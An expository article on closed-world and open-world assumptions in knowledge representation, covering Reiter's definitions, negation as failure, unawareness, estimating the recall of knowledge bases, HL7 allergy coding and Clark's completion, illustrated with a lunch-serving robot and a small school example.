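# Closed-World and Open-World Assumptions in Agent Reasoning and Learning

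## What the two assumptions say

An agent that makes the closed-world assumption treats a statement missing from its records as false, while one that makes the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. The distinction comes from research on databases and question-answering programs in the 1970s, but it applies to anything that draws conclusions from stored information. People routinely use both assumptions without noticing. Someone who finds no Tuesday train on a timetable concludes that there is none, but a doctor who finds no mention of a penicillin allergy in a patient's file asks the patient about it.

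A *knowledge base* is the set of facts and rules that an agent has stored about its domain. A *predicate* is a property or relation, such as "teaches", and an *atom* applies a predicate to named things, as in "a teaches B". A knowledge base *entails* a statement if the statement is true in every possible situation where the knowledge base is true, so a single counterexample rules out entailment. In first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not" that most of this literature uses, a knowledge base entails exactly the statements that an agent could prove from it.

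### Reiter's teachers

The standard definitions go back to Raymond Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, who used a very small school as the example. It has four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C) and four recorded facts about who teaches whom:

| Teacher | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | |
| b | | yes | |
| c | | | yes |
| d | | | |

When asked who does not teach B, most people look down the middle column and answer c and d. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is the empty set. To count c as an answer, the agent would have to prove "c does not teach B", and it cannot, because all four recorded facts could be true in a school where c also teaches B. Reiter called this result counterintuitive, but it is logically correct because nothing in the table indicates that its list of true facts is complete. For an agent to reach {c, d} under the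 open-world assumption, someone would first have to enter a negative fact for each of the eight blank cells.

The closed-world assumption supplies those negative facts automatically. For a knowledge base $KB$, collect the negation of every atom that the agent cannot prove:

$$\mathrm{Neg}(KB) = \{\neg P(c) : KB \nvdash P(c)\}$$

Here $P$ ranges over the predicates, $c$ over lists of names, and $\nvdash$ means "does not prove". A closed-world answer is whatever follows from $KB$ and $\mathrm{Neg}(KB)$ together. In the school example, "c teaches B" and "d teaches B" have no proof, so their negations go into $\mathrm{Neg}(KB)$ and the answer becomes {c, d}. Inferring "not $P$" from a failed proof of $P$ is called *negation as failure*.

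The closed-world assumption treats an atom as false only if it cannot be proved from the agent's facts and rules, and an atom missing from a table may still be provable. Reiter gave the example of a parts inventory that includes the rule "Foobar Inc. supplies all widgets". The table of suppliers has no row for Foobar and widget w1, but the rule implies that Foobar supplies w1. An agent that negated every atom without a row would contradict its own rule.

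Closure enlarges the knowledge base so that every atom can be either proved or disproved, whereas an open-world agent may know only that c is in Boston or in Vancouver. If a knowledge base entails such an either-or without entailing either half, closing it produces a contradiction. Closed-world conclusions are also *non-monotonic*, meaning that a new fact can overturn them, which never happens in ordinary deduction. For example, if we record that c teaches B, the answer shrinks from {c, d} to {d}.

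An open-world agent can answer a yes-or-no question with "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and it needs two attempts at proof to tell these apart. Reiter (1983) pointed out in *A Sound and Sometimes Complete Query Evaluation Algorithm for Relational Databases* that failure to prove a statement means "I don't know", not "no". To answer "no", the agent has to prove the opposite statement. The *local closed-world assumption* mixes the two rules by treating absence as falsity only for predicates that someone has declared complete. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) test language models on all three assumptions in *ClosureBench*.

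The main argument for the closed-world assumption is that it saves having to state negative facts. In Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default*, describing a toy scene of blocks on a table takes five positive facts about what supports what. Stating the negative information takes another eight specific facts and seven general laws, such as "nothing supports itself". Reiter observed that most of what anyone knows about any world is negative. An airline timetable that had to list every pair of cities the airline does not connect would be impractically long.

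Reiter attached a condition to the convention from the start, which is that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain". If the school's secretary does not know whether a teaches C, leaving the cell blank is a mistake, because the agent will conclude that a does not teach C. The agent cannot detect the mistake by reasoning from the knowledge base, since the four rows look the same whether or not they are complete. Completeness depends on how the records were made. Sometimes the people involved can agree to treat them as complete. In *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a user tells a program only which light switches are up, on the understanding that all the others are down. Reiter thought that most applications met the condition of total knowledge. That was reasonable for a company's own database in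 1977, since the company decides what its flights are, but it is much less reasonable for an agent that fills its own records by observing its surroundings.

### An older distinction, and a confusing one

The terms "open" and "closed" are a few years older than Reiter's definitions. They come from an attempt to make SCHOLAR, a program that taught South American geography by conversation, reason as loosely as people do. SCHOLAR was built at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975), in *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, credited the distinction between open and closed worlds to Carbonell and Collins (1973), in *Natural Semantics in Artificial Intelligence*. Carbonell and Collins (1974) recalled that early versions of SCHOLAR answered "No" when asked whether Brazil produces oil, only because nobody had included oil in the program's stored facts about Brazil.

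Their standard example contrasted a catalogue of moon rocks with a store of facts about the United States. If the catalogue lists no basalt, "no" is a sensible answer when someone asks whether the astronauts brought any back. If the geography store lists no American volcanoes, the sensible answer to whether there are any is "I don't know". Some questions make sense only when the set is closed. One can ask for the smallest block in a scene, but hardly for the least famous lawyer in the country. Whether a set is closed doesn't depend on its size. Carbonell and Collins noted that the American states form a closed set for most people, while the breeds of cattle, probably fewer in number, form an open one.

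Collins and colleagues also noted that whether a set is closed depends on what a person knows rather than on the subject matter: "Your closed set may be my open one." In their example, most American adults know the states well enough to be sure that Moldavia is not one of them. They may not know whether it is a country, however, and none of them can rule out a small American town of that name.

SCHOLAR also handled missing information in a way that neither of Reiter's rules captures. If asked whether Guyana produces rubber when it has nothing stored either way, the program compares how much it has on Guyana's farm products with how prominent rubber is in its entries for Peru and Colombia. If the Guyana entry is detailed and rubber is a major product in the countries that produce it, SCHOLAR infers that Guyana probably has none, because it would otherwise have information about it. Collins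 and colleagues called this a lack-of-knowledge inference and took it from recordings of human tutors. It can be wrong, as when one tutor used it to conclude that Venezuela was the only South American country making money from oil. But it treats missing information as evidence whose strength varies, which for many real records is more accurate than treating every missing fact as false or every one as unknown.

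A decade later, John McCarthy's short memo *Formalizing Open Reasoning* (1988) used almost the same terms for a different distinction. It called reasoning closed if it takes place in a "predetermined deductive framework", such as predicting the planets' motions from Newton's law or solving a linear programme, and open if it does not, such as planning a children's party. There may be an earthquake during the party, and depending on its size, the adults may have to give first aid, take the children home, or just explain the shaking and carry on. Nobody could list in advance the variables that such a plan depends on. McCarthy added that science also involves open reasoning, and that common sense also involves closed reasoning, such as arithmetic.

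The two vocabularies are easy to confuse because an agent can use a closed-world rule as part of what McCarthy called open reasoning, provided it can revise its framework when something unexpected happens. Closed reasoning in his sense is monotonic. Open reasoning, he argued, has to draw conclusions from the absence of information. For example, the parents plan the party without allowing for an earthquake because nothing suggests one. The closed-world assumption allows this kind of step. Conversely, an agent that answers "unknown" to every unsettled question may still be doing closed reasoning if its list of questions is fixed.

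### Facts, objects and possibilities

An agent can assume completeness for more than the cells of Reiter's table. It can treat the *facts* as complete, which is the closed-world assumption proper. It can treat the list of *objects* as complete, so that the table has no missing rows. It can also treat the *possibilities* as complete, meaning the predicates it has words for, the hypotheses it considers, and the labels it can give to what it sees. In the school example, a gap in the possibilities would be a whole table that nobody thought to draw up.

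Closing the set of objects takes two assumptions, which Reiter (1981) listed separately from the closed-world assumption in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*. *Domain closure* holds that the individuals in the database are "all and only the existing individuals". The *unique-name assumption* holds that different names stand for different individuals. The answer {c, d} depends on both. If the school has a fifth teacher, e, who is missing from the staff list, the answer may leave e out. If "d" is a nickname for b, the answer wrongly includes d, who does teach B. The open-world answer to the teacher question also depends on domain closure, because in the 1977 set-up the agent looks for answers only among the listed teachers, however it interprets the blank cells.

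An agent can relax these assumptions one at a time. To record that some unknown supplier supplies part p3, Reiter gave that supplier a new name and left out the axioms that would make it distinct from the known suppliers A and B. It then follows from the database that A does not supply p2, but it no longer follows that A does not supply p3, because the unknown supplier might be A. If the list of objects is left open, the agent must also reason about objects that have no name yet. The method in *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) applies each general rule to the names in the knowledge base and to a limited number of generic extra names. With no extra names, the method reduces to domain closure.

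No single axiom closes the set of possibilities, and designers often close it without saying so. A learning program that considers ten hypotheses about its environment relies on *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is among the ten. An image classifier trained on cats and dogs makes what *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the closed set assumption, that no other classes exist. The same work also calls dropping that assumption "open world", and Dietterich's *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) similarly uses the term for a world with novel categories and unknown failure modes. Handling such a world demands much more than reading a blank cell as "unknown", and papers about "open-world" agents may mean either.

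A household robot that cooks lunch can make a mistake at each of these points. Suppose it keeps a list of the people in the house (Ana, Ben and their grandfather) and their allergies.

Ben has a nut allergy that nobody entered in the robot's records. If the robot treats those records as complete, it serves him nuts. This failure comes from treating the facts as closed, and the robot can avoid it by leaving the missing entry as unknown and asking.

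Suppose the robot does ask about all three and gets correct answers, but a visiting cousin joins them at the table. The robot concludes that everyone can eat the food, which is true of the three people on its list but not of the cousin. Names can also cause errors. If the school sends a letter warning that "Benjamin" can't have nuts, the robot may take Benjamin to be another child who isn't at lunch and give Ben the nuts.

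Now suppose the list includes every person under one name, with every allergy correct. The grandfather takes a medicine that is dangerous with grapefruit. The robot has a predicate for allergies but none for interactions between food and medicine, so it can't mark the interaction as unknown or ask about it. Similarly, if its camera system sorts every bulb on the counter into onion, shallot or garlic, it has no correct category for a daffodil bulb that someone has left there.

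### Known and unknown unknowns

Ben's blank cell is a *known unknown*, a question that the agent can state but cannot answer. The grapefruit is an *unknown unknown*, something that matters but is missing from the agent's vocabulary or list of hypotheses. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, used this distinction to divide the history of the field into three periods. Until the early 1980s, researchers worked mostly on fully known worlds such as chess. From about 1980, they learned to put probabilities on the variables they were unsure of. Dietterich considers work on unmodelled phenomena a third period that has only begun.

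Probability alone lets an agent reason about known unknowns but not unknown ones, because a probability distribution divides belief only among the outcomes on a list. McCarthy gave calculating with an already fixed distribution as an example of closed reasoning. Designers cannot complete the list either, for two reasons that Dietterich gives. First, nobody can enumerate every precondition of an action. For a car to start, for example, it needs fuel, a charged battery, working parts and no potato in the tail pipe. Second, a model that covered everything would be so complex that learning its parameters would take an enormous amount of data.

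Economists and logicians study the same gap under the name *unawareness*. *Awareness* (Schipper, 2014) defines it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. In its running example, the owner of a firm has thought of a possible lawsuit but not of a possible new use for the product, while a buyer has thought of the new use but not of the lawsuit. Each is uncertain about one event and unaware of the other. Modica and Rustichini try to define unawareness in terms of knowledge alone. Under their commonly used definition, an agent is unaware of $E$ if it does not know $E$ and does not know that it does not know $E$.

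Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, objects that this definition counts some agents as unaware when they are not. An investor may be sure that a firm is profitable when it is actually a fraud. The investor does not know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and does not know that they lack this knowledge. The definition therefore makes the investor unaware of the firm's profitability, even though they have been thinking about it constantly. The objection also applies to the robot. When the robot reads Ben's blank cell as "no allergy", it is overconfident about a question it has, but in the grapefruit case it doesn't have the question at all. More caution about blanks would fix only the first problem, and a definition that treats the two as the same would hide this difference. Holliday instead defines awareness as an ability to draw a distinction. Roughly,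 an agent is aware of $E$ if it can divide the possibilities it has in mind into those where $E$ holds and those where it does not.

Researchers disagree about whether a fixed list of possible states can represent unawareness at all. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argued in 1998 that the standard models rule out unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) accepts their theorem but denies that it is general enough to support that conclusion. It then proves its own impossibility result from widely shared assumptions, and argues that two important notions of awareness do not satisfy one of those assumptions.

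On any of these accounts, a system that answers "unknown" does not thereby consider new possibilities, because it can give that answer only to a question it already has. The *ClosureBench* tasks illustrate this. In one, a software service has passed its tests, and the facts do not mention whether it has approval for deployment. Belardinelli and colleagues switch the correct answer about approval between unknown and false while keeping the list of predicates the same. A model can call the approval "unknown" because "has deployment approval" is on the list. If a court order is actually blocking deployment and no predicate mentions courts, the open-world reading is no more help in identifying the obstacle than the closed-world one.

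An agent can still allow for gaps of this kind in general terms. Schipper (2022), in *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness*, extends the formal models to express the thought "there might exist something that I am unaware of". A robot with that thought has some reason to let a person check the lunch before serving it, although the thought gives it no reason to suspect grapefruit in particular.

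## Deciding which parts of a model to treat as complete

The lunch robot could have kept Ben safe by asking about every blank in its records, but that would have left it little time to cook. Its designer has to decide, for each predicate, whether the robot may read a blank as "no". The decision depends on how common the property is, how reliably the source records it, and how much harm a wrong "no" would do compared with the trouble of asking.

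### What a blank is worth

Let $p$ be the probability that an atom is true before the agent looks it up. For an allergy, this could be the share of patients who have one. Let $r$ be the *recall* of the source, meaning the share of the true facts of that kind that it records, and suppose that the source records no falsehoods. A blank can then arise in two ways. Either the atom is true and the source missed it, which has probability $p(1-r)$, or the atom is false, which has probability $1-p$ and always leaves a blank. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a blank hides a truth is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

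$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{not recorded}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + 1 - p}$$

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have an allergy, so that $p = 0.10$:

| Recall | Allergic, with an entry | Allergic, blank | Not allergic, blank | Chance that a blank hides an allergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 5 | 900 | 5/905, about 0.0055 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 900 | 50/950, about 0.053 |
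| 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 0.10 |

The top row is the closed-world assumption, where recall is 1 and a blank reduces the chance of an allergy to zero, however common allergies are. In the bottom row, the source records nothing, so a blank doesn't change the agent's estimate. In every row below the top, a strict open-world agent answers "unknown", whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million. That answer is correct but doesn't help the robot decide whether to serve the nuts.

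To turn this probability into a decision, suppose that a wrong "no allergy" is 100 times as bad as asking, and that whoever the agent asks answers correctly. If a blank hides an allergy with probability $q$, reading it as "no" has an expected loss of $100q$, compared with 1 for asking, so the agent should ask whenever $q$ is above 0.01. With a recall of 0.95, the expected loss from not asking is about 0.55, so the designer can close the predicate, but with a recall of 0.5 it is about 5.3, and the agent should ask.

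The break-even recall in this example is about 0.91. It rises to about 0.99 if a wrong "no" is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, which may be more realistic for an allergy that can kill. The break-even recall is lower for a rarer allergy. If only one patient in 2,000 had the allergy, $q$ would be below 0.01 even for a source that recorded nothing. The designer could then close the predicate at the original ratio, but the source would have contributed nothing to that decision.

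### Arguments from ignorance

Philosophers call this inference the *argument from ignorance*, which concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or true because nobody has shown it to be false. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) note that it has counted as a fallacy since John Locke, although scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative evidence.

Walton's *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995) defends many everyday uses of the argument from ignorance and gives the Salem witchcraft trials as one example of misuse. It treats "lack-of-knowledge inference", Collins and colleagues' name for SCHOLAR's guess about rubber in Guyana, as another name for the same argument. One way to separate good uses from bad is to look for an unstated premise. For a timetable, Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance* identifies this premise as the assumption that the timetable lists every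 departure. But the argument then works only if the source is complete, and few real sources are.

On the Bayesian account, arguments from ignorance vary in strength. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, hold that the textbook fallacies are weak inductive arguments, not unsound ones. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extend the idea to other supposed fallacies, such as circular arguments, and argue that their strength depends on content as well as form. In the allergy table, the argument from a blank to "no allergy" has the same form in every row, but it is about ten times as likely to mislead at a recall of 0.5 as at 0.95. At Salem, even an innocent defendant could hardly have proved that they were not a witch, so the lack of proof was almost no evidence of guilt.

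Much of the debate concerns *epistemic closure*, the principle that "if p were true, then p would be known to be true", which corresponds to a recall of 1 in the formula. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* connects the principle to Reiter's closed-world assumption and to a definition by the linguist Benoît de Cornulier. On that definition, John knows whether P if (1) he knows P if P is true, and (2) he knows that condition (1) holds. The second condition matters to a designer because an agent with a complete record can't infer that something is false from its absence unless it has some reason to believe the record is complete.

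People also apply closure to what others leave out. Hahn and coauthors build it into Bayes' theorem to explain how faint praise can make someone look worse. If a reference for James mentions only that he is punctual and polite, the reader may think less of him, assuming the referee would have mentioned anything better.

There are objections to relying entirely on closure. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, criticizes the concept and Walton's work, and proposes a scheme in which the argument establishes only a presumption. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some arguments from ignorance are convincing even where closure need not hold. The presumption of innocence looks like such a case, since a court acquits for lack of proof even if the alleged crime is of a kind that seldom leaves any.

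The objection seems right about the form of the argument, but the cost rule can also explain the court case. An acquittal is a decision about how to treat someone, and convicting an innocent person is bad enough to justify acquitting even when recall is low. Likewise, an agent that finds no permission to delete a file should leave the file alone, even if its list of permissions is very incomplete. But it should not store "permission does not exist" as a fact, because another task might use that fact where a mistake would have different consequences, such as drafting a complaint that nobody ever gave permission.

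### Estimating recall

Population statistics often supply $p$. Recall is harder to find because it depends on facts that the source lacks. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines recall relative to an ideal knowledge base that contains every true statement of the relevant kind. This definition works only if the predicate is clear enough for a full list of such statements to exist. Playing the violin was one of Einstein's hobbies, but it is unclear whether eating chocolate was another, so no source can be complete for "hobby". A designer who cannot state what a full list would contain should leave the predicate open.

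The most direct evidence of completeness is a count. If Marie Curie won 37 awards and the knowledge base lists two, its recall for her awards is 2/37, or about 5%. Texts often give a count without listing the items, such as the number of people who have won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Wording can also hint at completeness. "Curie brought her daughters Irène and Eve to school" suggests that she had no other children, because readers would expect the writer to mention them. Classifiers trained to detect such hints were only moderately successful, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 45% to 75% on the five predicates tested.

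When the total is unknown, one can estimate it with a method from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a pond, a biologist catches and marks seven, releases them, and makes a second catch the next day. If 40% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about 40% of the fish in the pond, which therefore holds about 17. That 40% is the recall of the first catch. A hospital could estimate the recall of its allergy records by interviewing a random sample of patients and checking what share of the allergies they report are already on file. The second sample must come from outside the database, because an agent that samples from its own database will find every item already there and estimate a recall of 100%.

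For a knowledge base that volunteers edit, such as Wikidata, each edit can be treated as a draw from the real-world members of a class. If edits in some period touched $n$ different members, $f_1$ of them exactly once, the Good-Turing estimator puts the recall of the class at $1 - f_1/n$. The class is probably missing many members if every item comes up only once, and is probably nearly complete if every item comes up repeatedly. In tests on Wikidata, estimators of this type converged to the true number for five of eight classes. They assume independent draws, so one contributor who adds a long list at once can make a class look far less complete than it is. One correction caps how many new items count from any one contributor.

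A different approach compares an entry with others of its kind. Recoin, an extension to Wikidata, shows a traffic-light rating based on which common properties an item lacks. Paris should have a population figure, for example, because 82% of capitals do. The rating helps editors decide what to fill in next, but Recoin cannot detect that Paris lacks a property if every other capital lacks it too.

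Razniewski and colleagues advise looking for counts first when assessing an existing knowledge base. They recommend using statistical patterns only when all other methods fail, because statistical patterns are the least reliable. They also describe most of the estimators as proofs of concept. A designer should therefore check whether the decision would change if the true recall were somewhat lower than the estimate. In the allergy example, an estimate of 0.95 is only 0.04 above the break-even point of 0.91.

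### The partial-completeness assumption

Programs that learn rules from knowledge bases need a default assumption about millions of missing facts, and nobody can estimate recall for each one. Testing a rule such as "a child's father is the husband of the child's mother" requires counterexamples, but these knowledge bases store no negative facts. Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues (2013) introduced the *partial-completeness assumption* in *AMIE*, a system for learning such rules, to supply the counterexamples. If the knowledge base has at least one value of a predicate for a subject, the program assumes that it has all of them, but if it has none, the program makes no assumption about the missing values.

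Suppose a rule predicts birthplaces for 100 people. The knowledge base records the same birthplace for 40 of them, a different one for 10, and none for 50. A closed-world score counts the 50 missing birthplaces as errors, so the rule scores 40/100. The partial-completeness score leaves those 50 people out, so the rule scores 40/50. In a test on YAGO2, a knowledge base of about 940,000 facts, the 30 best rules by the closed-world score made 113,000 new predictions, of which 32% were correct. The 10 best rules by the partial-completeness score made 135,000, of which 39% were correct.

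The assumption suits some predicates much better than others. Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases*, measured how often it holds in a later version of YAGO:

| Predicate | Complete, among all subjects | Complete, among subjects with at least one value |
|---|---|---|
| place of birth | 16% | 100% |
| citizenship | 2% | 97% |
| spouses, past and present | 38% | 84% |
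| universities graduated from | 80% | 70% |
| children | 55% | 36% |

A person has only one birthplace, so a single correct entry must be complete. For children, the assumption did worse than treating every record as complete, probably because many people with no recorded children have none, whereas someone with one recorded child often has another. In Wikidata the figure for children was only 15%. These numbers come from modest samples. For most of the predicates without a fixed number of values, crowd workers searched a few web pages for missing entries on 200 subjects, and the researchers kept only the 55% of answers on which all three workers agreed.

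The same study trained AMIE to predict which records are complete, and it found some rules that a designer could write by hand. For example, the list of children is complete for anyone who is not an adult, and the list of parents is incomplete if it has fewer than two entries. For place of death, using the class "living people" raised the F1 score from 60% under the closed-world assumption to 99%. Marriage remained difficult, and the learned rules scored lower on it than the plain closed-world assumption did.

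### How health records code absence

Hospitals cannot leave a blank allergy list to a default of this kind, so their data standards provide a way to record why the list is empty. *Resource AllergyIntolerance*, part of the FHIR format for exchanging health records published by the standards body HL7 (Health Level Seven International), tells implementers to distinguish a patient with no known allergies from one whose allergies nobody has reviewed. The preferred way to record the first case is a dated entry in the allergy list with the code for "no known allergy". In the second case, the list stays empty, with the reason "notasked".

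HL7's *CodeSystem* (2024) defines six reasons for an empty list: nothing known after reasonable investigation ("nil known"), not asked, withheld for privacy, unavailable (for example, because the patient is unconscious), not started, and closed, which here means only that the list is no longer in use. The first reason requires a positive statement by a clinician and rules out "a default position asserted by a computer system", so software is not allowed to infer "nil known" by negation as failure.

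With these codes, the agent can use different recall values in the formula for entries that would otherwise be identical blanks. For "not asked", recall is zero, so the chance of an allergy stays at 0.10. For "no known allergy", recall is high but below 1, because patients can report only the allergies they know about, and someone who has never taken penicillin may not know how they react to it.

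The standard also lets a clinician treat one part of an allergy list as complete and leave the rest open. One of its sample lists combines "no known food allergies" with a serious penicillin allergy and makes no general statement about other drugs. If a clinician later adds an intolerance to grape flavour, the statement about food no longer holds. HL7 asks for the old negative entry to be marked "refuted" so that other systems stop relying on it. *just facts maam* (2016), a blog post by a health-standards specialist, points out that a later nut allergy doesn't necessarily refute an earlier "no known allergies", because the patient may have developed it in between. A system used to decide what to prescribe today must drop the old statement, but one used to reconstruct why a doctor prescribed something last year needs a record that the statement was true then.

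These distinctions can disappear when data move between systems. HL7's *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide*, a format for sharing records across borders, has separate codes for "no information about allergies" and "no known allergies". But HL7's *Absence of Information Mappings* (2020) found no equivalent for the first in SNOMED CT, a widely used medical vocabulary, so a system that stored only SNOMED codes would have had to leave the entry blank. The *FHIR New Zealand Patient Summary IG* adds a code for lists that are empty because the source system was unreachable, so the patient's allergies may be recorded elsewhere.

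### Signs that a predicate was closed wrongly

An agent that has closed a predicate stops asking about its blanks, so it stops finding out when it is wrong. The simplest safeguard is to keep asking about a random sample of them. In the allergy example, 1,000 questions should reveal five or six allergies if recall is 0.95, and about 53 if it is 0.5. The sample estimates $q$ directly, without separate figures for $p$ and $r$. Some errors can also be detected from how the source was created.

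**Dependent omissions.** Suppose four sources each have a recall of 0.5 and none lists an allergy. If the sources are independent, the chance that the patient has one falls to about 0.007, low enough to close the predicate at the original costs. If three of them copied the fourth, the chance is still 0.053. Shared errors or identical formatting suggest copying.

Omissions can also cluster within one source. Suppose nobody interviewed 50 of the 1,000 patients, while the other 950 have perfect records. Overall recall is about 0.95, and the average blank looks safe to read as "no allergy", but the 50 patients include about five with an unrecorded allergy. The agent should ask those 50 about allergies and treat the other patients' blanks as "no allergy". It can often recognise the 50 because their other fields are blank too. The AMIE paper reports a similar pattern in knowledge bases built from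 a single source, which usually contain either all of an entity's values for a predicate or none.

A list that was complete last year may not be complete now. A list of books about Einstein that was complete in 2018 is now incomplete, although a list of his own publications probably still is complete. Researchers have therefore proposed dated, machine-readable completeness statements. The fact that a record has not changed is weak evidence that it is complete. When Galárraga and colleagues compared the oldest version of YAGO with a recent one, only 33% of the unchanged birthplace records were complete.

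**A source may be authoritative for one purpose but not for another.** *Toward Sensor-Based Context Aware Systems* describes software whose designer marks each set of rules as closed or open. If the designer marks a set as closed, anyone missing from a list of chronically ill patients counts as not chronically ill, regardless of how the list was compiled. A list that a clinic drew up to schedule check-ups may be complete for that clinic but not for the rest of the town. If another source contains an entry that a supposedly complete list lacks, the list may be incomplete. The researchers testing YAGO treated a public database of flights as complete for the airports it covered, found that YAGO listed more flights at some of them, and dropped those airports from the test.

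Allergy lists have limits of this kind even when clinicians keep them perfectly. A reaction to a vaccine may appear only in the immunisation record, which most systems do not search for allergies, so HL7 asks clinicians to enter it in the allergy list too. Reactions to heat, cold or light belong on the patient's general problem list instead. Harmful drug and food combinations, such as the grandfather's medicine and grapefruit, don't belong in the allergy list either, because they would affect anyone who took both.

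## Reasoning when the model is taken as complete

Reiter showed in 1977 that an agent can answer questions with a closed predicate without writing out the missing negations. It can look for ordinary proofs of individual atoms and combine the lists of answers, treating "and" as intersection, "or" as union and "not" as removal from the list of all objects.

The parts inventory now has three suppliers. Acme supplies part p1, which contains part p3 and widgets w1 and w2. Under one rule, any company that supplies a part also supplies everything inside it. AAA supplies widgets w3 and w4, and Foobar supplies all widgets. Someone asks which companies supply a widget used in p1 but do not supply p3. The agent can prove that Acme and Foobar supply such a widget. Acme is the only company it can prove supplies p3, so it removes Acme from the full list of suppliers, leaving AAA and Foobar. The answer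 is Foobar, the only company on both lists.

The order of these steps matters when a question contains "some". To find which teachers in Reiter's school have some student they do not teach, the agent must first remove the four recorded teacher-student pairs from the twelve possible ones, then drop the students' names. This correctly returns every teacher. If the agent drops the names first, it gets only d, the one teacher who teaches nobody.

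### When closure produces a contradiction

Reiter's method works only if the closed knowledge base is consistent. Suppose the school phones the lunch robot to say that Ana or Ben has a nut allergy, but the caller doesn't know which. Write this as "$P(a)$ or $P(b)$". The robot cannot prove $P(a)$, because Ben may be the allergic one, and it cannot prove $P(b)$ either. Closure therefore adds both negations:

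$$P(a) \lor P(b), \qquad \neg P(a), \qquad \neg P(b)$$

These three statements cannot all be true, and since a contradiction entails everything, the closed knowledge base is useless. A program that checks one atom at a time would not detect the contradiction. It would answer "no" about both Ana and Ben, and the robot would serve them nuts.

Reiter proved that this cannot happen to a consistent *Horn* knowledge base. A statement is Horn if it contains at most one positive atom when written as a list of alternatives joined by "or". Facts, rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and prohibitions such as "not both A and B" are all Horn. The school's message is not Horn, because it contains two positive atoms.

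A *model* is a situation in which every statement of the knowledge base is true, and we can describe it by the set of atoms that are true in it. If a Horn knowledge base is consistent, the atoms that are true in all its models form a model themselves, called the *least model*. These are exactly the atoms that the knowledge base entails. Closure adds the negations of the other atoms, which are all false in the least model, so the original statements and the added negations are true together and cannot contradict each other. The school's message has no least model. One of its models contains only $P(a)$ and another only $P(b)$, so no atom is true in every model, and the message is false if neither child is allergic.

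Prohibitions never affect the closed-world answers from a consistent Horn knowledge base, so the agent can ignore them when it answers questions. Reiter pointed out that it still needs them to check new entries. For example, if block C2 supports block C3 and someone enters that C3 supports C2, the agent can detect the mistake only if it has a prohibition against two blocks supporting each other.

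Jack Minker proposed the *generalised closed-world assumption* (1982) as a repair for knowledge bases that are not Horn. A model is *minimal* if no other model's true atoms are a proper subset of its own. Minker's rule negates an atom only if it is false in every minimal model. The minimal models of the school's message are $\{P(a)\}$ and $\{P(b)\}$. Each child has the allergy in one of them, so the agent negates neither atom. The grandfather's atom, $P(g)$, is false in both, so the agent concludes that he does not have the allergy. A Horn knowledge base has only one minimal model, its least model, so Minker's rule gives the same answers as Reiter's.

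$P(a)$ and $P(b)$ stay undecided only while the disjunction $P(a) \lor P(b)$ is all the robot knows. If someone records Ana's allergy, $\{P(a)\}$ becomes the only minimal model, and Minker's rule negates $P(b)$. The school's message allows for both children being allergic, so the conclusion that Ben is not allergic is only as reliable as the assumption that the allergy records are complete.

### Negation as failure and Clark's completion

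Since 1975, the programming language Prolog has treated a statement as false when an attempt to prove it fails. Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens (2017) explain why this troubled logicians in *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming*. In ordinary logic, facts and rules of the form "P if Q" never entail a negative statement, so the inference was unsound, yet its results were often what people wanted.

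Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, justified it by treating a program as shorthand for a stronger set of statements, its *completion*. The lunch robot might use a program with two rules, where the arrow means "if":

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{serve}(x) &\leftarrow \text{guest}(x),\ \text{not excluded}(x)\\
\text{excluded}(x) &\leftarrow \text{allergic}(x)
\end{aligned}$$

The program contains the facts that Ana and Ben are guests and that Ben is allergic. To decide whether to serve Ana lunch, Prolog first proves that she is a guest and then tries to prove that she is excluded. The only rule for exclusion requires an allergy, and the only recorded allergy is Ben's. The attempt fails, so "not excluded" succeeds and Ana is served.

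The completion replaces "if" with "if and only if", after collecting all the rules and facts for each predicate:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{serve}(x) &\leftrightarrow \text{guest}(x) \land \neg\,\text{excluded}(x)\\
\text{excluded}(x) &\leftrightarrow \text{allergic}(x)\\
\text{allergic}(x) &\leftrightarrow x = \text{Ben}\\
\text{guest}(x) &\leftrightarrow x = \text{Ana} \lor x = \text{Ben}
\end{aligned}$$

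The completion also states that Ana and Ben are different people. Ordinary deduction then shows that Ana is not allergic, so she is not excluded and is therefore served. Clark showed that every negative fact derived by negation as failure also follows from the completion.

Given only the rule "p if p", most people would say that p is false, since the only support for p is p itself. Reiter's closure also makes p false. The completion turns the rule into "p if and only if p", which is true whether p is true or false, so nothing follows about p. Prolog tries to prove p by proving p and never stops. The same problem arises whenever a definition is circular. Suppose a robot in the garden can reach the kitchen if it can reach the pantry, and the pantry if it can reach the kitchen. The completion allows a situation in which it can reach both rooms. Lifschitz, in *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable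 Model*, notes that the usual definition of a chain of links has unintended models of this kind.

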